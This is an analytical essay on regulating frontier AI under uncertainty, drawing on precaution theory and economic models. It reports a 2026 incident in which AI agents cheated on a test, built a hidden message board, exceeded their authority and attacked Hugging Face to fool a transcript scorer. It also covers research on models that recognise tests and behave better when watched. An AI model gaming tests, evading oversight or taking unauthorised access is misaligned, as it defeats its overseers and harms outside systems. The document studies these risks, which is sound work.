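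A pause by one company also does not bind its competitors. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in August that it was important to start building tools to coordinate such pauses across laboratories and countries.

OpenAI had difficulty withdrawing a model even when all the copies were on its own machines. On 25 July it stopped the model that had led the attack, and four days later it found and shut down another version from the same family. OpenAI expects other developers' models to have similar abilities soon, including some that cannot be withdrawn because anyone can download them.

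### How far AI can move while a law is in the making

METR measures AI progress by the length of tasks that models can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Anthropic estimated in *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) that this length doubles roughly every four months.

Suppose a law takes 24 months from first draft to taking effect. If the length of tasks that AI models can do doubles every four months, it would grow 64-fold in that time. Models that could do one-hour tasks when drafting began could do 64-hour tasks, or about eight working days, by the time the law applied. The growth would be about 11-fold if task length doubled every seven months, which is closer to the average since 2019, and 256-fold if it doubled every three months.

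Major laws can take longer than two years to pass. The American drug law of 1938 spent five years in Congress, and the EU AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. If Australia passes its planned AI safety law in June 2027, a year after the Medicare breach, models will have gone through three more doublings at the four-month rate, an eightfold increase.

These factors measure capability, and danger need not grow at the same rate. Harm also depends on how a model tends to behave, what it can reach and how well people protect themselves. After the July attack, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise computer systems during the same kind of test. Running the model with the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT could cut that rate more than a hundredfold without making the model less capable. Defenders also gain from better models, and businesses and public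 services can take years to adopt a new technology.

METR warned in May 2026 that its results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models had already reached that point. Another six doublings would fall entirely outside the range METR can measure well. In March it had corrected its figures for some recent models, lowering them by up to 20 per cent. Most of its tasks also come from software work with a clear right answer, so success on them is weaker evidence of how models perform at work where people disagree about what counts as success.

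A law that takes a long time to pass can still be up to date when it takes effect. A duty to report a break-in within 48 hours would be as useful for a model that can work for a month as for one that can work for a day. A rule that names particular tests or a particular level of ability will go out of date much faster.

### When a model recognises a test

Good tests could let developers find a fault without waiting for an accident. But a test can mislead them if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.

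In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use, and asked which came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best of these models, all now well over a year old, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. Anthropic investigated this in 2025 with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose replies during testing sometimes included a suspicion that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity they associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests, which suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test.

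The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were taking a test, and this made their behaviour worse. They had found the correct answers early on by cheating, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. The attack grew out of their continued search for a way to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check of transcripts. OpenAI calls this kind of reasoning about the test "metagaming".

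A good test result is harder to interpret when the model may have recognised the test. OpenAI later built a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, exceeded its authority in 48 per cent of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did, even without its usual safeguards, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra may be better behaved, or it may have recognised the situation, and we cannot tell which from the score. OpenAI's tests can still find faults, however, as they did in GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks later.

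OpenAI's answer is to combine tests with cautious use. In a post about models that work for long periods, the company says it paused internal use of one such model after several incidents, turned those incidents into new tests, and then restored limited access. In a statement quoted by IT Brief UK, it said that tests before release remain essential, "but deployment reveals behaviors they miss". This closely matches Wildavsky's argument for trial and error, which works as long as people can survive the behaviour that the tests missed.

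### Will there be a warning?

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, used the same phrase in a personal essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, and wrote in its subtitle that it "might be the last one we get". People who study AI risk disagree about how much can be learned from such warnings.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think mistakes made with weaker AI cannot teach engineers enough. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they distinguish the time before any AI could overpower humanity from the time after. In the first period, engineers can experiment, because people would survive a failure and could try again. But the engineers' methods must then work on a system more capable than any they have practised on, when a failure would allow no second try. Yudkowsky and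 Soares compare this with launching a space probe. Engineers test a probe on the ground for years and still sometimes lose it to a fault that appears only in space, where nobody can repair it.

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, had answered an earlier version of this argument in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that there may be a first critical attempt that has to succeed, but argues that engineers can still learn useful things from experiments and failures before it. If weaker systems cheat, hide things or ignore instructions, researchers can study those faults and test remedies while the stakes are still low.

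The events of 2026 give some support to each side. The faults behind the attack appeared in agents too clumsy to hide it, which fits Christiano's view. The agents got in one another's way and left tens of thousands of messages for investigators to read. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from taking private data. OpenAI can use all of this when it trains its next models.

The repairs give more support to Yudkowsky and Soares. The agents had a new message board a day after the tests restarted in July. OpenAI tightened its systems again in August, but a research model still reached the internet in September. Each repair dealt with a failure that had already happened, and the next failure took a different route. This was tolerable because people could survive each failure. The incidents do not settle the main question, since the agents were trying to pass a test rather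 than to overpower anyone. A system whose goal was to overpower people might avoid any small failure that would reveal that goal.

Safety work could also make small failures rarer without preventing a large one. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024) that some safety work may do more harm than good. They assume that AI will fail at some point, that a more powerful system will do more damage when it fails, and that safety measures let systems become more powerful before they fail. If all three assumptions are true, safety work delays the failure until AI is powerful enough to do more damage.

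An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the first assumption. Suppose a failure of today's system would do 1 unit of harm and end development, while a failure of the next system would do 10. Today's system has a 50 per cent chance of failing, and if it does not fail, the next one certainly will. The expected harm is 5.5 units. If safety work cuts today's system's chance of failing to 10 per cent, the expected harm rises to 9.1, because society is more likely to reach the dangerous system. But if the same work also halves the next system's chance of failing, the expected harm falls to 4.6, lower than with no safety work.

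The obvious reply is that failure is not certain. Another is that some safety measures reduce the damage from a failure rather than delay it. For example, training a model without internet access limits the damage it can do if something goes wrong. Cappelen and his co-authors consider both replies and think each faces difficulties, partly because a safety measure may have to be close to perfect to keep working as systems become more powerful.

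Their argument also depends on early failures making people stop or change direction, as the failure in the invented example does. The failures of 2026 led OpenAI to pause some of its training for two weeks in the summer and for 11 days in the autumn. Better reporting would let people learn from such failures without allowing more of them. OpenAI had evidence of the message board in May, about six weeks before the attack, and could have learned from it then with almost no harm done.

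## When is it rational to act before harm is proven?

Homeowners buy fire insurance without proof that their houses will burn. They weigh the price of the policy against the size and likelihood of the loss. A government can reason the same way. If a disaster would cost 1,000 and a precaution would remove a 1 per cent chance of it, the precaution is worth up to 10, even without proof that the disaster is coming.

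The reasoning gets harder when the probability is unknown, the loss would be permanent, or the precaution is expensive. Frontier AI raises all three difficulties. The break-ins of 2026 showed that agents can escape from a test, but not how likely a catastrophe is.

### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require protective action before a harm is proven. The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations summit in 1992. They agreed that when the environment faces a threat of grave or irreversible harm, they would not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. Principle 15 does not oblige a government to act, since ministers can still conclude that a measure costs too much or that the threat is not serious.

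The usual example of a strong version of the precautionary principle comes from a January 1998 meeting of 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. They agreed that people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". They also wanted the proponent of an activity, rather than the public, to bear the burden of proof. Their statement covers any threat of harm, not only serious or irreversible harm, and does not mention cost.

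Many rules lie between these two. In 2002 the American legal scholar Richard Stewart distinguished four, which run from mildest to strictest. The first allows a regulator to act despite uncertainty. The second requires a margin of safety below the level at which harm has appeared. The third requires the best available technology unless the activity's proponent shows that there is no appreciable risk, and the fourth bans the activity until the proponent has shown this.

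American drug law has put the burden of proof on manufacturers since 1938, so a fairly strong version of the precautionary principle can work when it covers one kind of product and the regulator knows what evidence to ask for. For frontier AI, a rule like Rio's would not allow doubts about catastrophe to delay an inexpensive measure, such as a duty to report break-ins. A rule like Wingspread's would have barred OpenAI from starting the test that led to the Hugging Face attack until it had shown that its agents could not get out, but there is no agreed standard for showing this.

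Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, defends the precautionary principle as a way to steer innovation rather than block it. He argues that precaution requires officials to examine the evidence more closely and consider a wider range of options, applying the same scrutiny to each, including doing nothing. This partly answers critics such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who objects that a rule against all risks would also forbid precautions. But this requirement does not determine which option officials should choose.

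### When should the worst case decide?

The economist Frank Knight distinguished in 1921 between risk, where people can put a number on the chance of harm, and uncertainty, where they cannot. Officials used to measuring risk sometimes leave uncertain dangers out of their analysis. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, gives the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which refused to discuss terrorist attacks in its environmental impact statements because it could not quantify them. Such omissions in effect treat an unknown probability as zero, which is an optimistic guess.

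More data may not help much. Records contain few extreme events, so the probability of the very worst outcome is the hardest to estimate from experience. Farber adds that the problem is worse in systems with feedback. If a microphone is already picking up a little sound from a loudspeaker, turning the volume down slightly helps a little, but turning it up slightly can produce a shriek.

One response, which decision theorists call maximin, is to ignore the probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule is absurd in everyday life. The economist John Harsanyi imagined someone in New York who must choose between a dull local job and a much better one in Chicago. Under maximin, this person should take the dull job because the plane to Chicago might crash.

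The philosopher Stephen Gardiner set out when the rule does make sense in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He took three conditions from John Rawls and added the last one himself:

1. The decision makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes that they cannot accept.
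4. The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

The Chicago job fails the test because the traveller knows that crashes are very rare and cares a lot about the better job. Gardiner thought some threats from climate change might pass it.

Frontier AI only partly meets the conditions. Informed people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from negligible to very high, which is good evidence that nobody has a reliable figure. Extinction is plainly unacceptable, but LeCun and Russell disagree about whether it is a realistic outcome. The hardest condition to meet is that people care little about the potential gains, since anyone who hopes AI will cure diseases does care about them. This condition is easier to meet if caution means a delay of a few years, because most of the gains would still arrive, though not for patients who die in the meantime.

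Farber proposes a rule for cases where the gains do matter. Officials identify the best and worst cases that are plausible enough to take seriously, then decide how much weight, α, to give the worst. Suppose one model of a danger predicts $1 billion of harm and another predicts $10 billion, and nobody knows which is right. With equal weights, officials would plan for $5.5 billion. If α is 0.9, they would plan for $9.1 billion, and if α is 1, they would plan for the full $10 billion, as maximin requires. When the best case is extremely good, as it may be with AI, the rule supports strong precaution only if officials give the worst case a very high weight. Farber likes the method because politicians and voters can understand the choice they have to make, but it doesn't determine which weight is correct.

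Sunstein objects to precaution in general but accepts it for two kinds of danger. When a harm would be irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, he thinks they should pay something to keep the ability to prevent it later, while they learn more. When a harm would be catastrophic, he thinks they should take special care over the worst case even if it is very unlikely. In the mildest version of this second principle, regulators count the full expected loss, which people tend to neglect when a disaster is improbable or far away. In stronger versions, they pay extra for a margin of safety, as people do when they buy insurance, or try to eliminate the worst case when they cannot estimate its probability. In every version, regulators still consider the cost of the precaution.

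### What is it worth to wait?

Sunstein's advice about irreversible harm rests on the economic concept of option value, the value of keeping the chance to use what one learns later. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher in the United States and Claude Henry in France separately showed that a decision maker who expects to learn more should be more reluctant to do something irreversible, even if they have no particular dislike of risk. An irreversible choice leaves them unable to act on what they learn later.

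Suppose a new technology would bring benefits of 10 in each of two periods. Using it at all, whether in one period or both, carries a 10 per cent chance of an irreversible loss of 150, so the expected loss is 15. The table compares the choices.

| Choice | What happens | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it in both periods | The benefits arrive, with the full risk | 20 − 15 | 5 |
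| Wait one period | Waiting reveals the truth, and people use the technology only if it is safe | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Wait one period | Waiting reveals nothing, so people still abstain | 0 | 0 |
| Run a trial at one-tenth scale | The trial reveals the truth, and any harm is one-tenth as large | 1 − 1.5 + 9 | 8.5 |
| Run a trial at one-tenth scale | The trial reveals the truth, but can cause the whole loss | 1 − 15 + 9 | −5 |

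If time alone reveals the truth, waiting is best. If waiting reveals nothing, it is worth 0, because using the technology in the second period alone would bring 10 and risk 15. Immediate use is then better. With these numbers, waiting beats immediate use only if it has a better than 56 per cent chance of revealing the truth. If the chance of harm were below about 7 per cent, immediate use would be better even if waiting were sure to reveal the truth.

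If the harm shrinks with the scale of use, a small trial is nearly as good as waiting, and much better if waiting reveals nothing. But if even a small trial can cause the whole loss, it is the worst choice in the table, since it carries the full risk for a tenth of the first period's benefit. If trials are this dangerous and nothing can be learned by waiting, the choice is between full use and none. Full use is still better with a loss of 150, but with a loss of 250 its expected value would be −5, and people should not use the technology.

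People who agree on the odds and the size of the loss can reasonably disagree about what to do, because they have different beliefs about where knowledge comes from and whether a small trial is safe.

Machine learning researchers have met the same problem. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) observe that nearly all learning theory assumes a learner can recover from any error. They describe a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. A learner with no other information cannot tell which is which, so no learning method can guarantee a good result. They prove that a learner can do well if it can ask a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations and apply the answer to similar ones. The proof is about software agents, but it shows what a society in the same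 position would need. Nobody has experience of governing a superintelligence, so there is no mentor to ask, and lessons from weaker systems apply only as far as the systems are alike.

### If knowledge comes with time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. In a disaster, every sector that uses the new technology suffers damage, and the damage is larger when the technology is more capable. Only some of these sectors can switch back to the old technology.

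An imaginary planner decides when each sector should switch to the new technology. The planner compares this year's gain from switching with the expected loss, which is the chance of a disaster this year multiplied by the chance that the sector gets stuck and by everything it would then lose. As years pass without a disaster, the planner grows more confident that none is coming. The planner learns this at the same speed however many sectors use the technology.

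In one example, a planner starts out believing there is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back. If no disaster occurs, the planner's estimate falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40. The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first, in the sectors where the damage would be smallest, and speed up later, so that the economy takes about 40 years to switch completely.

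A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly if its potential damage is larger than what it produces. When Acemoglu and Lensman raise the technology's growth rate from 2.6 to 3.8 per cent a year, the switch to it takes almost 60 years. This is partly because the potential damage grows faster too. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, so a short delay loses little by comparison. If the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

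Private companies in this model would switch to the new technology too early because other people bear part of the damage. Sectors might also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, a social media company could profit from a technology that spreads disinformation and harms democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax set separately for each sector could correct this. A simpler policy would keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors for a fixed time.

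The 40 years are not a forecast or a recommendation for AI. The two technologies start out equally good. After 20 years, the slower-growing version of the new one is only 13 per cent better than the old, so the planner gives up little by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman warn that the right numbers are hugely uncertain. They also acknowledge that early use might help people learn about the dangers faster, or might increase those dangers.

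### If knowledge comes with use

The economist Joshua Gans changed the assumption about learning and reached different conclusions. In his model (Gans 2024, *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*), people discover a harm only by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely. If half the economy adopts a harmful technology, the harm has a 50 per cent chance of coming to light in the first period, and if the whole economy adopts it, the harm is certain to come to light.

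In an invented example without discounting, full adoption of a technology brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods, but also does damage of 50 in each if the technology is harmful. If nobody could learn anything, people should adopt it only if the chance that it is harmful is below 20 per cent. The table shows the best level of adoption in the first period for chances above and below 20 per cent.

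| Chance that it is harmful | Nobody can learn | People learn by using it and can withdraw it | People learn by using it and cannot withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | Full | Full | 57% |
| 22% | None | Full | 44% |

When people can withdraw a technology, the chance to learn from using it is a reason to adopt it faster. Even at 22 per cent, where they should expect a small loss in the first period, finding out whether to continue is worth more than that loss. When they cannot withdraw it, the optimist slows down, and the pessimist still adopts some of it to learn. With these numbers, someone well above the line, say at 25 per cent, should not adopt an irreversible technology at all.

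Gans calls the alternative "lab learning", in which researchers find the harm without releasing the technology. Nobody then needs to adopt the technology to learn about it. If adoption is irreversible, an optimist has a reason to wait, because researchers may learn more in the laboratory. Gans expects lab learning to work well when a product behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as many medicines do, and badly when the harm depends on how people respond. For example, researchers could not easily discover in a laboratory how chatbots affect pupils' motivation over several years.

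This is Wildavsky's defence of trial and error in mathematical form, and it has the same limit. Gans mainly has in mind lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which all leave a public able to react. In his model, damage is also proportional to use, so a small release can do only small harm. He suggests that governments prepare in advance to limit the damage and pay for research on several different AI designs. Without that research, the dominant design may be so far ahead by the time a harm appears that there is nothing to switch to.

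### How much risk is prosperity worth?

In both of these models, society survives the disaster. In *The AI Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2024) asks how far to go with a technology that could greatly speed up economic growth but might also cause human extinction. In one calculation, he assumed a 1 per cent chance of extinction in every year of AI-driven growth. According to Stanford's business school, where he works, he found that people would accept a substantial chance of extinction in exchange for the growth.

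That answer depends on how much people value being richer. Jones's calculation assumed log utility, a common choice under which every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. If people are more averse to risk than this, extra wealth soon adds very little to their well-being, which has an upper limit however rich they become.

A simplified gamble, again with invented numbers, shows how large the difference is. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 6 units, and AI would either make everyone 50 times richer or kill them. With log utility, a year of the richer life is worth about 9.9 units, and people should accept up to a 39 per cent chance of death. If instead no amount of wealth could make a year worth more than 7 units, they should refuse any gamble with more than about a 14 per cent chance of death, however rich it would make them.

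Jones also considers the possibility that AI would reduce mortality. If the survivors of the gamble above lived twice as long, even the more cautious people should accept a risk of up to 57 per cent, because extra years do not lose their value as quickly as extra money does.

These percentages are startling, and they count only people alive today. Anyone who gives weight to future generations should accept far less risk, because extinction would prevent all of those lives. The calculation also treats humanity as one person with one attitude to risk. In reality, a majority might accept a gamble that a minority finds intolerable, and the minority would have to face it too. Economics cannot settle whether the majority is entitled to impose that risk. In Jones's model, nobody learns about the danger as time passes, so waiting has no option value.

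### Speed limits and deadlines

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) analyses a model in which people learn about a technology both by expanding it and by letting time pass, but cannot undo the expansion. Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), gives the reason: people who have learnt to build bombs will always know how to.

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the company knows at least as much as the regulator and is keener to take risks than society is, either because others would bear much of the harm or because the company would collect an unusually large share of the gains. They prove that, under the model's assumptions, an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best guaranteed result, whatever the company knows and however much it likes risk. This policy caps how far the technology may expand in each period, and the regulator adjusts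 the cap as evidence comes in. It is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never later have a reason to abandon.

The regulator sets the limit at the speed it would choose with its own information. A company that likes risk will usually go as fast as the limit allows. If it chooses to go slower, it has probably learned something worrying, and society gains from its restraint.

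Koh and Sanguanmoo leave it to democratic deliberation to decide where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it. They also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not done significant harm and had taught people a great deal. They wrote this at the start of June 2026, less than three weeks before an agent broke into the Medicare portal. That break-in did no grave harm either, so their judgement may still be right. But a good outcome is weak evidence that the risk was low, and the same was true of the forty years without an American nuclear catastrophe.

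In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) separates the danger of having a powerful model, which grows with every month that people use it, from the danger of building a stronger one, which arises with each advance. A pause in development removes only the second danger. Existing models stay in use, and if nobody uses the time to make them safer, reaching the same level of capability more slowly can increase the total risk.

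The benefit of delay therefore depends on how much protection safety research provides, which Gan notes nobody has measured. Gan studies a government that promises to keep the risk of catastrophe below about 1 per cent a month and to delay development by no more than a year, for fear that a rival will catch up. In the main example, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. Safety research would have to cut the danger from the final model to about a fifty-seventh of its unprotected level. This would take at least 17 months, even if a company devoted all its computing power to the research.

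The government can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as Gan's central assumption. A policy of doing safety research first and then resuming development requires research to be somewhat more productive than that minimum. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years. All of these figures come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, rather than from measurements, so they illustrate the argument but don't establish how dangerous AI is.

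A risk limit can sound stricter than it is. The AI Futures Project gives the example of limiting each company to a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe a month. If five companies each ran that risk independently, the chance of a catastrophe within a year would be about 45 per cent.

### Where frontier AI may not fit the models

Several of these results depend on the assumption that harm grows in proportion to use. This assumption is reasonable for lost jobs or bad medical advice. It fails for a model that could help one person start a pandemic, or one that could copy itself to other machines, because a single copy might be enough to cause the harm. It also fails when a company publishes a model's weights, since nobody can limit a public file to a tenth of its users.

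The models of Acemoglu and Lensman and of Gans are also about adoption. The planner decides who may use the technology, while its development is taken as given and does no harm by itself. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI test, before any customer was involved. Gans describes the laboratory as a safe place to learn, but in this case it was not, and a rule about product releases would have applied too late to prevent the attack.

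Acemoglu and Lensman's planner grows more confident as time passes without signs of danger. This is reasonable if a dangerous technology would probably have shown such signs by now. Suppose people initially think there is a 20 per cent chance that a system is dangerous, and a dangerous system would have a 90 per cent chance of misbehaving in a trial. If the trial goes well, their estimate should fall to about 2 per cent. If a dangerous system could recognise the trial and had only a 10 per cent chance of misbehaving, the same result should lower their estimate only to about 18 per cent. If developers also replace the system every few months, a year without trouble from one model is weaker evidence about the next, whereas the planner watches for the same possible disaster for decades.

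Finally, most of these models have a single decision maker who can wait. Gan allows for a rival, but only by putting a fixed limit on the delay. In the worked example, suppose another country will use the technology whatever happens, and the loss would fall on everyone. Using it now is still worth 5. Waiting one period is worth −5, because the country that waits runs the same risk and gives up the first 10. If the rival can be persuaded to wait too, both countries regain the option to stop, and waiting is again worth 9.

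## What are the strongest objections to acting early?

A precaution can itself do damage. It may keep a medicine from patients, prevent engineers from finding a fault, or give a government powers it later refuses to give up. Some critics also think the danger from AI is too speculative to justify restricting anyone.

### Precaution carries risks of its own

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein argued that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including the precaution itself. A regulator who must prevent all possible harm cannot allow a new nuclear power station, because the reactor might melt down. But the regulator cannot refuse it either if coal would supply the electricity instead, because coal pollution kills people.

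Sunstein thinks people find the precautionary principle helpful only because they overlook some of the risks. They overestimate dangers that come easily to mind, they dislike a loss more than they value an equal gain, and they tend to trust whatever seems natural. With AI, people can picture a machine that escapes much more easily than they can picture a patient who dies because researchers did not find a drug in time.

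The philosopher Daniel Steel replied in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that a precise rule can avoid the paralysis. The rule must specify how bad a harm has to be, how much evidence is required, and what precaution follows. Under Steel's consistency test, officials may not take a precaution that the same rule would forbid. Suppose a rule covers any threat that could plausibly kill a million people, and a new AI model might help someone make a pandemic virus. The rule would cover the model, but it would not forbid a six-month delay for testing unless someone can show that the delay could also plausibly kill a million people.

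Delaying a model could cause irreversible harm. About 60 million people die every year, so if the model would quickly have led to treatments that prevented one death in thirty, a six-month delay would result in a million more deaths. Nobody has good evidence that any particular model would do this, so the rule still permits the delay. A ten-year delay would be harder to defend, and a permanent ban could give up so much that it would itself count as an irreversible loss.

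Sunstein's objection therefore succeeds against a rule as broad as the Wingspread statement. It does not rule out precautions against grave and irreversible harm, and Sunstein himself accepts such precautions. But regulators still have to judge their own measures by the standard they apply to developers.

### Experiments make technology safer

The American policy analyst Adam Thierer contrasts two starting points for the law in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), an essay on the blog Technology Liberation Front. The law could require developers to get permission by proving that an innovation is harmless, or it could let them go ahead unless someone shows a good reason to stop them. Thierer calls the second approach permissionless innovation and prefers it for almost all AI.

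Like Wildavsky, he thinks that a law which blocks experiments leaves faults uncorrected. Society also loses the benefits of those experiments, and these losses are easy to ignore because the benefits never appear. Drug regulation suggests that the losses can be large. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the American drug law of 1962 had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Drug research became less productive in Britain too, so the law probably does not explain the whole fall.

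Thierer also doubts that officials can write well-targeted rules before they have any experience of a technology, because they may regulate problems that never arise and miss the ones that do. Few people writing rules for AI tests in 2022 would have thought to mention message boards that agents build for themselves. Officials also rarely revisit old rules. Thierer cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that the US government had never updated 68 per cent of federal regulations. He would rather rely on lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law, which apply after something has gone wrong.

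These remedies work badly for the largest harms. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1986 that a company has too little reason to prevent damage it could not afford to pay for. If a company worth $1 trillion risks causing a $10 trillion disaster, it can lose only a tenth of what it might destroy. Lawsuits would also be impossible after human extinction, because no courts would remain.

Thierer does accept the strictest controls when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic", or a direct threat to life. He joins the list with "or", so an irreversible harm might qualify even if it is improbable. His clearest example is autonomous weapons. He wrote the essay six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and did not discuss whether a general-purpose model could also qualify.

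His approach suits most uses of AI, such as translation and spam filters, where people can survive and correct mistakes. It is less convincing for frontier models, because he expects critics to prove the danger with a proper risk analysis, and the developer holds most of the evidence they would need, including test results and incident records. It is unfair to put the burden of proof on critics unless the law gives someone outside the company access to that evidence. His complaint about outdated rules is easier to address, since a legislature can make a rule expire on a set date unless lawmakers renew it.

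### What if AI is a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. They argue this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said again that he expects the effects to take decades.

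They reason that after a method is invented, companies must still build products with it and people must change how they work. These steps are slow, especially where mistakes can do serious harm. For example, the health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its clues was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant that the doctor had spotted the infection. Even popular products can have a small effect at first. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

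If AI spreads this slowly, regulators have time to watch each use and correct it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they could be wrong, so they also offer an argument about how governments should act when experts disagree:

1. A useful probability comes either from a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or from an exact model, as in poker. Neither exists for an AI catastrophe. Forecasters can offer only personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude.
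2. Nobody can reliably calculate the effects of restricting AI either. A restriction might prevent a catastrophe or make one more likely.
3. A liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
4. Governments should therefore choose policies that people with different values can accept, and that at least do no harm if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

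"AI as Normal Technology" calls a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against the intentions of its developer or user, a "speculative" risk, and compares it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but further measurements all but ruled that out. The paper argues that research might similarly show that the true risk from misaligned AI is zero, so governments should prioritise reducing the uncertainty. But research alone might not be enough. Astronomers had seven years to respond to an asteroid that was not becoming more dangerous as they studied it, whereas AI companies keep building more capable systems while researchers are still studying the risk.

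In the meantime, Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, as Wildavsky did. Many of their proposals would help however AI turns out, such as whistleblower protection, incident reporting and better defences against cyberattacks. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI. Governments might do this with licences, chip export controls or bans on publishing model weights. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the knowledge is already too widespread for this to work, and that having only a few powerful models would create single points of failure.

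For the most capable models, one of their proposals fails their own test of doing no harm if its assumptions are wrong. They recommend promoting competition in AI, including by publishing model weights, while acknowledging that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They suggest proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course, but nobody can recall weights once they are published.

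*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published in May 2026 before the break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare, refines the argument. It acknowledges that slow adoption does not protect people from misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to change how they work. Safety then depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Software tools have found security faults faster than any human for years, and defenders have gained a lot because they know their own systems best. The paper argues that restricting access to the best models would gain at most a few months before similar ones became widely available, and that governments should use the time to protect places such as hospitals, schools and power grids, and to improve checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

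Commentators drew different lessons from the Hugging Face attack. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, blamed the company for neglecting basic engineering. Albergotti (2026) wrote in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* that the attack had tested the hope that people could use AI to defend themselves against a rogue AI, and that this defence "came up short". Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) calls the attack an early example of AI going rogue, but notes that the agents never copied their weights out of OpenAI's systems.

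Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026). They agree that known security methods would have prevented the attack, but they do not think these methods will be enough for more capable agents. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do and to invest more in controlling those agents. They also propose standards for how AI companies organise themselves, to curb the industry's habit of moving fast and breaking things. Their 2025 essay mostly favoured regulating how people use AI rather than how companies develop it. The new proposals seem to rely more on rules for developers.

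The events of 2026 fit Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience better than their account of how companies would control AI. In 2025 they had argued that a system would get access to important decisions only after behaving well in less important ones, and that companies would immediately shut down one that broke the rules. But OpenAI's agents took access that nobody had given them, and staff let the test continue after an alarm. Resilience varied between organisations. For example, Hugging Face detected the intruders and shut them out within days, while Services Australia noticed nothing until OpenAI emailed. A country that relies on resilience has to strengthen its weakest organisations, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government has done little of this so far.

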